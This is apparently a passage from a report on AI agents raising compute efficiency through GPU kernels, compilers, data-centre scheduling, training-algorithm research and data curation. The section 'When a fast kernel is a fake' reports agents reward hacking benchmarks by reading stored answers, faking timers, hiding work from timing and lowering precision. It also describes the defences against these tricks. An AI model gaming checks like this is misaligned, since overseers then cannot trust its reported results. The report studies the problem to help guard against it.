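Requiring agents to read reference material on writing kernels didn't help either. In a separate comparison, the team made half of the agents read it and left it optional for the rest, and the final speeds were about the same. In 2024, one of Owen's interviewees doubted that AI models knew enough about chips to write fast code for them. By late 2026, a lack of written guidance no longer seems to be the main obstacle, although this test used an early version of the system and agents in both groups could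 look things up.

The archive also let agents build on slow kernels that a simple search for the fastest kernel would have discarded. On one problem, when the best kernel ran at 9.71 times the baseline's speed, the controller asked for a complete rewrite of the attention part to use new instructions on the B200. The first attempt reached only 1.52 times the baseline. The next agent fixed a fault in how the code used the chip's registers, which raised the speed to 7.10 times. A third agent combined the new attention code with the best parts of another kernel and reached 13.97 times. Descendants of the slow rewrite eventually reached 27.36 times. About a third of the best kernels in the run had an ancestor that was at least 10% slower than the leader at the time.

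Progress can also be gradual. *KernelArc* (2026) tested another multi-agent system on four SOL-ExecBench problems and found that one kernel improved through library settings, fusion and better measurement, with no large change of algorithm. That kernel was for one of the two problems on which Amazon's system finished behind the baseline.

### When a fast kernel is a fake

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer and said the kernels it wrote were often 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outside programmers reran some of them and found they were far slower than claimed. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited flaws in the test. One flaw was that the test left the reference program's correct answer in memory, where a kernel could read it instead of calculating it.

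Other early results also shrank under closer inspection. Qu and colleagues cite a stricter re-evaluation of KernelBench in which the best model's speed-up fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, which is a slowdown.

NVIDIA met the same problem while building SOL-ExecBench. Its checks rejected 589 submissions from its own agents, or 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking. These were the most common methods:

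| What the kernel did | Share of submissions | How the benchmark guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the problem required | 6.4% | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Replaced the timing function with one that gave a false time | 3.3% | Checks that nothing has altered the timing functions |
| Moved work to a separate queue that the timer didn't cover | 2.5% | A ban on using several queues |
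| Saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing | 1.6% | Fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses |

The benchmark also clears the chip's cache before each timed run and has a language model read the submitted code for suspicious patterns. NVIDIA treats a kernel that appears to beat the roofline limit as a reason to investigate. The ban on several queues also rules out some legitimate ways to make code faster, but Lin and colleagues accept that because large language-model kernels rarely benefit much from them.

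Even a kernel written without cheating can be wrong. A faulty kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing, and half of Amazon's kernels are longer than about 7,000 lines, too long for people to audit at the rate the agents write them. One early kernel ran at 5.73 times the baseline's speed and passed every official test, but gave inaccurate results when Amazon's software tried it on inputs of other sizes. Fixing it reduced its speed to 4.17 times the baseline, although later versions of the corrected kernel reached 15.20 times.

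Amazon's checks also found kernels that timed several versions of themselves on first use and kept the fastest. The team came to regard this as reward hacking and banned it. On one problem, speed fell by 6% after the ban, but the search soon made up the loss.

Testing of this kind lowers the risk of errors but can't rule them out. Qu and colleagues found that tools that can prove a program correct don't yet cover the B200's newest instructions. A company that puts thousands of machine-written kernels into a training run therefore has to rely on its tests, and a subtle error could affect months of computation before anyone noticed.

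### The ceiling

Amazon's results give an idea of how much room is left below the hardware limit. This table compares its speed-up so far on each of the three leaderboards with the one a perfect kernel would achieve:

| Type of problem | Amazon's average speed-up over the baseline | Speed-up of a perfect kernel | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.04× | about 10× | about 2.5× |
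| Fused blocks | 3.62× | about 10× | about 2.8× |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 9.19× | about 38× | about 4× |

The room left is probably smaller than it looks. The roofline calculation assumes that a chip can sustain its full speed, but real chips slow down when they get too hot or draw too much power. (The limit can also be slightly too strict. It depends only on the size and shape of the data, so a kernel that takes advantage of repeated values might legitimately beat it.)

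In Amazon's run, the first 2% of the kernels tested delivered 81% of the total improvement in score. This somewhat exaggerates how early the gains came, because the score flattens out at high speed-ups, and a few kernels kept getting much faster for a long time. Still, the agents spent most of their effort on the last fifth of the improvement. That was worthwhile for a place on a leaderboard, but a company with other uses for its chips would have stopped much sooner.

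A new chip or a new type of model creates room for improvement. The low-precision problems had the most room because many of them use a 4-bit number format that the B200 supports and that software libraries have barely caught up with. About 77% of Amazon's final kernels contain instructions for the B200's new matrix circuits, and none contain the equivalent instructions for the previous generation of chips. Lin and colleagues argue that engineers working by hand can't keep up indefinitely with both new hardware features and more complex models. Automated search can shorten the period in which a new chip runs old or poorly adapted code. If good kernels take days instead of weeks to produce, the developer gains those weeks of faster computing, then sees little further improvement until the chip or the model changes again.

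## Compilers and data-centre scheduling

Engineers were automating the search for fast code, mainly with machine-learning compilers, well before language models could write code. *TVM* (2018), the paper behind a well-known open-source compiler, describes this search as historically labour-intensive and highly specialised. Because TVM is seven years older than AlphaEvolve, its history gives some idea of how well automated gains last in use.

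### What a compiler has to choose

A model reaches the compiler as a graph of operations. A typical sequence might be a matrix multiplication, an addition and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The blogger maderix explains in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* that XLA, the compiler Google uses to train Gemini, merges all three into one kernel.

The compiler then has to decide how that kernel does its arithmetic. In its plainest form, a matrix multiplication is three nested loops: one over rows, one over columns and one that adds up the products for each entry. To tile the matrices, the compiler cuts each loop into several shorter ones. Ansor, an automatic tuning system built on TVM, cuts the row and column loops into four levels each and the adding loop into two when it compiles for an ordinary processor. If each loop runs 1,024 times and every cut divides evenly,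 there are 286 ways to cut the row loop, 286 for the column loop and 11 for the adding loop:

286 × 286 × 11 ≈ 900,000

Timing them all at one second each would take more than ten days for just one operation at one size. The compiler also has to choose which loops to run in parallel and which to write out in full, so the total runs into billions.

The best kernel can also depend on the settings of the software that groups and schedules users' requests. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of 1,000 kernel configurations and 100 request-handling settings, which makes 100,000 combinations per operation. It finds no general tool that searches both together.

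### Autotuning step by step

Autotuning is automatic search through these choices, guided by measured or predicted speed. In TVM's original version, an expert wrote a template for each operation, with blanks for numbers such as block sizes, and the compiler searched for the best values. By 2020 TVM had more than 15,000 lines of templates, and new operations and chips kept adding to them. Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Ansor*, replaced the templates with general rules, so that the search could also choose the structure of the program. It works like this:

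1. Ansor splits the model into small groups of operations. ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, has 29 distinct groups.
2. For each group, it generates a few outline programs, usually fewer than ten, and fills in the details at random.
3. It changes and recombines these programs. For example, it might halve a block size at one level and double it at another, which keeps the program valid.
4. A learned cost model predicts how fast each program will run, from features such as its arithmetic and memory access. It can compare tens of thousands of programs in seconds.
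5. Ansor times a small batch of the most promising programs on the chip.
6. It retrains the cost model on the new timings and goes back to step 3. It spends most time on the groups where a further gain would do most for the whole model.

Ansor typically needs fewer than 30,000 timings on the chip to tune a whole model, because its cost model screens out most of the bad programs first. The cost model's mistakes do limited harm, since Ansor chooses the final program by its measured speed and uses each round of timings to correct the predictions. Ansor also mostly avoids the wrong answers that troubled the kernel-writing agents, because it uses only a small set of loop transformations, and the compiler can check that they preserve the result.

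Ansor ran models up to 3.8 times as fast as the best existing alternatives on an Intel processor, up to 2.6 times as fast on an ARM processor and up to 1.7 times as fast on an NVIDIA graphics chip. The gain was smallest on the NVIDIA chip, perhaps because NVIDIA's engineers had already put the most work into their own kernel library.

### A learned rule in a production compiler

LLVM is a general-purpose compiler that many programming languages rely on. One of its jobs is inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can allow further simplifications, but the extra copies can make a program larger. LLVM's developers had written a rule by hand for deciding when to inline.

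*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to decide which function calls to inline, replacing LLVM's hand-written rules. The model produced programs up to 7% smaller than those compiled with LLVM's own minimum-size setting, and the code is now part of the main LLVM repository. The same model still worked well after developers had spent months changing the programs.

*Magellan* (2026) took up the same problem with AlphaEvolve, which wrote new rules as ordinary code. After a day and a half of searching, it found one that beat LLVM's handwritten rule. Inlining suits this kind of search because a poor decision can make a program bigger or slower but can't make it wrong. Google DeepMind has since said that AlphaEvolve's ideas for compiler optimisation cut software's storage footprint by nearly 9%. These savings are in size and add little to effective compute.

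### From a faster kernel to a faster model

Speeding up a single kernel usually speeds up the whole system by less. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to improve a matrix multiplication kernel for small batches, cutting its running time by 18–23%. In software that runs GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the improved kernel raised output on one chip by up to 7.6%, about what Amdahl's law predicts if the kernel took a third of the running time. With the model split across four chips, the difference was too small to measure.

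The same agents merged several steps of a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. In the better of two tests, a call to the new kernel was 6.2 times as fast as a call to the existing library, but the chip's working time improved only 1.2-fold. Most of the 6.2-fold speedup came from launching fewer kernels and handling memory more simply. A system that had already removed those delays would gain much less.

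There may be little speed left to gain on a mature chip. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, are giving up compatibility with PyTorch's whole-model compilation to get the best speed from the newest hardware, and are adding a portable set of layers for users of other chips. According to PyTorchKR's *vLLM의 하드웨어에 구애받지 않는 모델* (2026), the portable layers come within 3.4% of the specialised ones on NVIDIA's H100, averaged over three recent models.

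Engineers also have to find many of these gains again for each new chip. Apache TVM (2026), the project that maintains the compiler, says automatic scheduling and tuning tend to be tied to particular kernels and hardware generations. If the compiler requires them, a new chip feature can force a redesign before anyone can use it well. The project's latest compiler, TIRx, therefore makes them optional. Ye and colleagues' cost model has the same limit, as it covers only the B200 and the H100.

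Judging by this record, better compilers will probably speed up a well-tuned system by a modest percentage, and speed up poorly written code by more.

### Do agents still need compilers?

If an agent can write code for the chip directly, a compiler may be unnecessary. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Triton, a language in which programmers write kernels in terms of blocks of data. Triton's compiler normally translates kernels into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. In the study, GPT-6 Astra did the translation instead, using tests and timings to guide its revisions, on 12 common kernels and 10 from recent research papers.

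The results ranged from 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's tuned output. Simple operations ran within about 1% of Triton's speed, while convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image, ran 1.17 to 2.23 times as fast. The largest gain came from a kernel for compressed models, where the AI system found a way to feed packed one-bit weights straight into the chip's matrix circuits. Repeat runs varied, with five attempts at FlashAttention on the B200 giving speed-ups from 1.08 to 1.37.

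The model correctly translated randomly generated programs that matched no known algorithm, so it wasn't just reciting kernels from its training data. It also followed the code when a kernel had the name of one function and a request for another in its comments.

This ability is very new. On a standard matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.5 reached 0.87, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97, and GPT-6 Astra matched it.

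One objection is the cost of using AI to write kernels that change often. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds, while producing one for convolution or matrix multiplication with the AI system cost about $5 to $12. That is negligible for a kernel that will run for months, but a researcher who changed such a kernel 50 times in a day would spend up to $600. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, argues that it makes no sense for language models to reproduce fast, specialised algorithms one token at a time. Klaiber expects them to run compilers as tools, much as they now call a video encoder instead of encoding video themselves. But Klaiber also expects them to write many of the kernels and much of the compiler code for new hardware, so the disagreement with Costa and colleagues is narrower than it appears from the titles.

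Correctness is harder to deal with. In one experiment, Costa and colleagues accepted a kernel only if Volta, an existing verification tool, could prove it equivalent to the Triton version. Volta didn't support many of the B200's newer instructions, so the AI system had to avoid them. These were the speeds relative to Triton:

| Kernel on the B200 | Tests only | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00× | 1.00× |
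| Matrix–vector multiplication | 1.15× | 1.15× |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 0.24× |
| FlashAttention | 1.37× | 0.78× |
| Convolution | 1.35× | 0.77× |

Costa and colleagues then extended Volta to cover most of the missing instructions. The new version could verify the unrestricted code for 10 of the 12 common kernels and 6 of the 10 recent ones. This partly closes the gap in proof tools that Amazon's team had reported. However, the part of Volta that users have to take on trust grew from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and an error in it could let a faulty kernel through. Volta also treats numbers as exact, so it can't detect rounding errors.

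Some kernel programmers are already working without the intermediate layers. In *Retire the Abstractions*, Sul and Ré (2026) describe how their Stanford group built a library of reusable components in 2025 to write megakernels, which are single kernels that do the work of many. In 2026 the group wrote one with AI agents, without the library. Sul and Ré expect specialised languages for NVIDIA chips to start disappearing in about a year. They also point out that teams would lose the benefit of testing the same shared code, so ten teams with their own machine-written kernels would have ten separate sets of bugs.

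TVM's developers want to keep the shared layer for a similar reason. In their November essay, *Rethinking abstractions in the agentic era*, quoted by Barber (2026) in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, they accept that agents may one day make the compiling itself unnecessary. But they think agents will still need a common representation of programs, with tools to analyse and verify them, because otherwise each agent has to use tokens and time reinventing those tools.

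An experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this, though the team includes Tianqi Chen, the lead author of the original TVM paper. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same task and budget in two set-ups. In three runs with a compiler's representation and error checks, the median result was 1.14 times the speed of a tuned baseline. In three runs where the model wrote low-level code directly, the median was 0.93 times. The ranges overlapped, and all the runs were on one kernel, for a method of clustering data. A newer model might also need less help, given how much GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessors at writing PTX.

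Reorganising code with a compiler helps some models more than others. *The Canonical Parallel Form as a Substrate for Parallelizing Compilers* (2026) tested three open-weight models on programs' original code and on versions that a compiler had reorganised to show what could run in parallel. The reorganised code raised one model's speed-up by a factor of 1.25. It made no clear difference to the other two models' speed-ups, though one of them used 63% fewer tokens on a typical kernel and the other used 51% more.

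Barber also reports contrary evidence from Together, a company that runs AI models for customers. Its agents spent about 20% of their time reading source code to find the relevant parts, which a compiler's representation might have saved. But they produced faster systems with the full source, because the representation couldn't express some of the best changes. A library of expert knowledge reduced their speed-up by 25–31%, and a list of expert strategies did worse than asking for the fastest possible code.

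Barber, who works on Triton at Meta, concludes that compilers are breaking up into separate tools for checking, measuring and narrowing the search. OpenAI has already begun to change Triton in this direction. It removed a feature that automatically merged each multiplication and addition into one instruction, which could slightly change a kernel's results. It used its coding agent to add the instruction explicitly to the kernels that needed it. Small edits now have more predictable effects, which makes the code easier for an agent to search.

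### Scheduling jobs in a data centre

A scheduler decides which machine runs each job. If a machine has half its processors free but no free memory, no new job fits and those processors sit idle. A better rule for combining jobs can put those processors to use without a new chip or model, and engineers can test the rule by replaying records of past jobs.

AlphaEvolve found such a rule for Google. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, say it continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. For a hypothetical fleet of one million AI chips, that would be:

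1,000,000 × 0.007 = 7,000 chips

Over a year, 7,000 chips provide about 61 million chip-hours, a quarter of what the 100-day training run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's computing resources also include ordinary servers for services such as Search, so only part of the actual saving would be available for AI research.

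The rule saves 0.7% every year, without compounding. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as a widely used estimate suggests, it rises by 0.7% in a little over two days. But scheduling has almost no feedback delay, and the recovered machines can start running experiments as soon as the rule is in use.

AlphaEvolve has also improved how Google's systems store data. A cache keeps a small amount of data where it can be read quickly, and a replacement policy decides what to discard when the cache fills up. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, while earlier efforts had taken people months. In Spanner, Google's large distributed database, AlphaEvolve reduced the extra data written for each storage request by 20%. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much faster either change made its machines. As with kernels, the time saved may matter more than any speedup, because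 engineers can repeat a two-day search whenever the workload changes.

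## Training algorithms and model architectures

A better training algorithm reaches the same loss, or the same capability, with fewer operations, whereas better kernels and schedulers let chips perform more operations in the same time. The improvement might be a new architecture (the arrangement of operations inside a model), a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text) or a better schedule for the size of those adjustments. Chips limit how much kernels can improve, but nobody knows of a comparable limit for training algorithms, so the gains from them can be much larger.

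### How researchers estimate progress

Developers rarely retrain old models with new methods, so researchers usually estimate progress from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to real models.

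To bring in time, Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make every parameter and every token worth more each year:

**N_eff = N × e^(at) and D_eff = D × e^(bt)**

Here t is the number of years since a fixed date, and a and b are the rates of progress. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D in the scaling law with these effective quantities, then fitted it to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they attribute the difference to algorithms.

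Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is model size and D is the amount of training data, so gains in effective model size and effective data multiply. For example, if effective model size doubles every 20 months and effective data every 14.5 months, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months. Ho and colleagues' main estimate was also 8.4 months, with a 95% range of about 5 to 14 months, which implies that algorithms became about 2.7 times as efficient each year. Growth in compute still contributed more than algorithms did to the improvement in models over the period.

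The method assumes that everyone who trained a model in a given year had equally good algorithms, but the developers with the most compute may also have had the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite a critique by the economist Parker Whitfill, which suggests that correcting for this could cut the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

### Estimates from 1.6× to 60× a year

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three estimates of how long the required compute takes to halve. They measure different things, although their values are close. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 8 months is for pretraining. The 6-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The estimate of 7½ months comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score with open models and divided out the effect of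 cheaper hardware.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a trend for each level of capability, using the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. It then averages the trends using subjective weights. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, partly because a small model can learn from a larger model's output. Epoch AI points out that researchers usually count only the small model's compute in such cases.

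At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates progress of 1.6× a year for small models of a fixed size. Tadepalli combines four estimates into a single figure of about 2.5× a year.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training a small model to a fixed loss | 1.6× |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates, for language and image models | 2.5× (range 1.5× to 7.5×) |
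| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models, net of cheaper hardware | about 3× |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training, best guess | 10× (range 2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a given capability | about 60× |

If efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold in two years, while at 60× a year it falls 3,600-fold. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research can become a self-sustaining loop, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

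### Most of the gain came from a few changes

Gundlach and colleagues took a more direct approach. They put old components back into a small modern Transformer, one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and extrapolated the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360× since 2012:

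352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The better balance between model size and training data came from a correction to an earlier scaling law. Guidance from 2020 was that developers with 100 times as much compute should make their models about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much data. Research in 2022 on a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow at about the same rate, which would be roughly tenfold each.

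The benefits of both the Transformer and the new balance depended on scale. Together, the two account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithms might have been just 20×, less than the 32× that hardware would gain in ten years under Moore's law.

This also means that measured progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, so a developer who trains ever-larger Transformers appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM. The same models show no gain when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

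The exact numbers are uncertain because the final experiments took only three days on eight old chips. Changing the difference between the slopes of the two loss curves by up to 25% in either direction would put the total gain anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. This calculation keeps the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and other methods give an even wider range. The experiments also did not cover reinforcement learning or any innovations since 2023.

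Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that the paper may even understate the role of scale. The paper assumes that mixture-of-experts layers give a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. However, Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain and better data might.

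### When two loss curves cross

Automated researchers mostly test ideas on small models, so scale-dependent gains are a problem for them. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves show how a small test could even pick the wrong method. Once the unavoidable loss is subtracted, the remaining loss with C operations of training compute is:

**Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093**

**LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067**

The Transformer's curve starts higher but falls faster. To find where they cross, set them equal:

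C^0.026 = 86.2 / 39.7 ≈ 2.17, so C ≈ 9 × 10¹² FLOP

The last column of this table shows how many times less compute the Transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with the amount in the first column:

| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss with the same compute | Transformer's compute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 6.23 | 6.60 | 0.5× |
| 10¹³ | 5.34 | 5.33 | 1× |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 2.80 | 7× |
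| 10¹⁹ | 2.12 | 1.47 | 49× |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 0.78 | 340× |

An agent that tested at 10¹² FLOP would reject the Transformer. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, it would see a good result but have little idea that the gain could reach a factor of hundreds with more compute. The point where the curves cross is only illustrative, because Gundlach and colleagues fitted them to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP and above, and real models may behave differently below that.

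The opposite mistake is also common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A trick might work only at one model size, for example because it corrects a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that was poor for that size.

An agent can guard against both mistakes by testing each idea at several sizes and comparing the slopes. But testing at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP takes 111 times as much compute as testing at 10¹⁶ alone. The slopes also have to be very accurate, because extrapolating to a frontier model greatly magnifies small errors.

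A good algorithm may also help little until there is enough compute to use it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training compute caps the improvement a model can get from better algorithms. Automating research could then produce a leap in algorithms but little immediate improvement in models. But Forethought argues that more compute makes good algorithms easier to find as well as more useful. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly written version would have beaten an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly have missed it.

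### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of progress on a small model is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) covers the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

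That looks much faster than 1.6× a year, but many of the early records came from adding techniques that researchers already knew. Gundlach treats the contest as a measure of all the progress since GPT-2's release in 2019, and about 30× over seven years is 1.6× a year. He estimates that nearly all the speed-up came from using fewer operations. Faster code and other improvements in how the chips ran contributed only about 1.1×, perhaps because the starting code was already well tuned.

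By April 2026, four of the records were credited jointly to a human and an AI agent. The agents improved two kernels, adjusted how the model's layers connect and how work is split between chips, and changed the training schedule. One agent also discovered that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but recent records set by humans looked similar, and four examples are too few to show a difference.

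METR gives several reasons for caution. The training data of the agents' underlying models may have included the ideas, or papers that suggest them. The record lists only successes, so nobody can tell how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how much the humans guided them. Training a model this small may have little in common with training one a thousand times larger, and pretraining is only one part of AI research.

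Some ideas from the contest work at scale. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an optimiser that a human contributor introduced in the third record. But Gundlach found slightly larger gains in small models than in bigger ones, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, doesn't expect some of the other tricks to scale.

### Ten thousand experiments on one optimiser

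In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce 19 of the existing records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code tried to set new records in a version of the contest that fixes the model and data. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the winner is the one who reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps.

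The agents ran about 10,000 experiments, using around 14,000 chip-hours. Claude Code's best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. That is 2% fewer steps, but not necessarily 2% less compute, because this version of the contest doesn't limit how long each step takes.

The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent beat the baseline. Their progress otherwise relied heavily on ideas from human contestants. Claude Code found one of its most useful methods only because the team had to restart it, which prompted it to check the latest public submissions.

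The agents also made mistakes that could cause them to miss a good algorithm. When they tried a new optimiser, they didn't always retune the learning rate, so they may have rejected methods that would have worked with the right setting. Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, even though a model's loss often improves most during that fall. Both agents kept adding components and rarely tested whether they could remove any. When the team had Claude Code remove unnecessary parts and retune the rest, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

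People stepped in about 100 times over the two weeks, mostly to check on progress. Claude Code also tended to decide that it had run out of ideas and wait for instructions, which left it idle for about 22 hours in the first phase. Prime Intellect regards the results as a lower bound on what agents could do, because the set-up was fairly rough.

### Autoresearch and Recursive

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released autoresearch, which reduces automated research to a very simple loop. As *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026) explains, it gives an agent one chip and one file of training code:

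1. The agent changes the file. It can change the architecture, the optimiser, the size of the model or anything else in the code.
2. The program trains a model for five minutes.
3. It measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of unseen text. Fewer bits mean better predictions.
4. The agent keeps the change if the score improved and reverses it if not, then tries another.

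This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Fortune (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, let it work overnight on one of the company's models. It ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19%. Shopify's model probably had more room for improvement than the speedrun code, which dozens of people had already tuned.

The time limit makes experiments easy to compare on one machine, but it also favours changes that happen to suit that machine. A larger model may score worse only because it can't process enough text in five minutes. One chip performs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time, assuming the earlier example's round figures of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation. The full training run in that example used about three billion times as much.

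Recursive's system follows a similar cycle but runs many lines of research at once and applies what it learns from each experiment to later ones. In June 2026 Recursive reported that it had improved the best validation score for training a small model on a fixed budget from 0.9372 to 0.9109, where lower is better. The score fell by only 2.8%, but the new method reached the old score 1.3 times as fast. If algorithms normally improve by 2.5× a year, a gain of 1.3× equals about three and a half months of progress, provided it holds for large models.

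On the NanoGPT speedrun, the same system cut the record by 2.8%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Contestants had been working on it for two years, so there were probably fewer improvements left to find.

### Large gains that take longer to confirm

Training algorithms are the strongest candidate for the largest gains because improving them lets developers get more out of every chip. A 1.3× gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut the compute needed for a training run by 23%, whereas AlphaEvolve's improved kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

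Confirming such a gain is much slower than testing a kernel, though. The 100-day run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example takes 240 million chip-hours. Suppose a company tests a new algorithm at a thousandth of that scale, with one run using the new algorithm and one using the old. Each run takes 240,000 chip-hours, or ten days on 1,000 chips. One chip could test about 33,000 kernels in those ten days.

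Whether the test is worth it depends on the size of the gain:

| Gain | Chip-hours saved in the full run | Number of tests the saving would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 2% fewer operations | 4.8 million | 10 |
| 1.3× efficiency | 55 million | 115 |

If only one in 20 promising ideas from small experiments survives at scale, it makes sense to test an idea at full scale if it might give a 1.3× gain, but not if it might save 2%. A company could test several small improvements together, but their effects often overlap, and it would be hard to tell which ones had helped. Agents are currently best at finding these small algorithmic gains, which are the least worth confirming. Better judgement about which ideas will scale would help more than having more ideas.

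Even after an improvement tests well, a company gets the full benefit only in its next training run. Some improvements could speed up small experiments sooner, but those experiments are useful only if they predict what will happen in a large model. Speeding them up with a trick that works only at small scale could make their results less predictive.

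## Training data and practice tasks

A developer can also raise algorithmic efficiency without changing the training algorithm, by giving the model better material to learn from. AI systems help choose which existing text to train on, and they also write new text and build environments, the graded practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Much of this work is slow and repetitive when people do it by hand, so it is a natural place for early gains from automation.

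### Choosing and mixing existing text

Most openly developed language models learn mainly from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, puts its size at about 10 petabytes and notes that much of it is spam or junk. Developers therefore filter it, remove duplicates, and decide how much of the remainder should come from each kind of source.

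It's hard to judge a data filter if the model and the training method change at the same time. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) therefore fixed the model, the training code and the tests, so that only the data differed. Contestants started from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens. The project's own filters kept about 3.8 trillion of them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 6.6 points higher on a broad knowledge test than the best earlier model with open data, and used 40% less compute.

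People designed those filters. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave that job to AI agents. Each agent had to pick 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. It could write any selection rule but couldn't change the model or the training recipe. It had ten attempts and saw the test scores after each one.

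| Who chose the examples | Average score | Share of the full-data gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no extra training) | 28.8 | 0% |
| Random choice, best of ten | 32.5 | 45% |
| ICONS, a published human-designed method | 33.3 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 33.3 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 agent | 33.7 | 59% |
| Nobody (all 665,000 examples used) | 37.1 | 100% |

The best agent recovered 59% of the gain with 1.5% of the data. Its lead over the human-designed method is small and may be partly luck, because the agents chose their best attempt using the same tests that produced the final score.

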